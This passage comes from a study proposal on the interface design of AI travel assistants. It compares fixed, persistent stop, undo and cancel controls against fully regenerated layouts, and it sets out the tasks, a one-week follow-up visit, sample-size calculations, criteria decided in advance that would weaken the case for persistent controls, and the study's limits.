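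| Retention after a week | Participants return to a new chat and have to end the travel club trial | Success and time without help |

The instructions should describe the goal without naming the button, since recognising a renamed control is part of the difficulty. Participants who never stop the assistant must stay in the analysis, because leaving them out would make the harder version look faster. The researchers should ask participants what they think has happened, since some may wrongly believe that the hotel booking has been cancelled.

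The second visit is important because, according to *Calm Agent* (2026), which controls should persist across brief, repeated visits is still an open design problem. Short tests can also miss problems that build up over time. In Kim and colleagues' study of Maru, approval of the baseline fell sharply as people continued working.

If the true success rates for undo were 70 per cent in one group and 85 per cent in the other, the study would have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference with 160 people in each group. It should include enough older people and screen reader users to analyse their results separately, which would probably require a larger sample.

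The researchers should decide in advance which results would count against persistent controls. The case for them would weaken if people using full regeneration stopped the assistant just as quickly, pressed no more wrong buttons and used undo just as successfully as people with the fixed frame, both on the first day and a week later. It would also weaken if people overlooked the fixed frame, or pressed "Stop" out of habit when they needed to cancel a booking, or if the frame made planning the trip much slower without preventing mistakes.

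A small study that finds no clear difference could still miss a meaningful disadvantage for full regeneration. If about 85 per cent of people succeed at undo with either version, a study with 160 people per group could normally rule out a disadvantage of more than ten percentage points. Ruling out more than five points would take about 630 per group. Even then, the result would be evidence only against the need for fixed places and labels. Because every control in the study works, it could not show that people are safe when a model leaves out "Cancel" or connects it to the wrong action.
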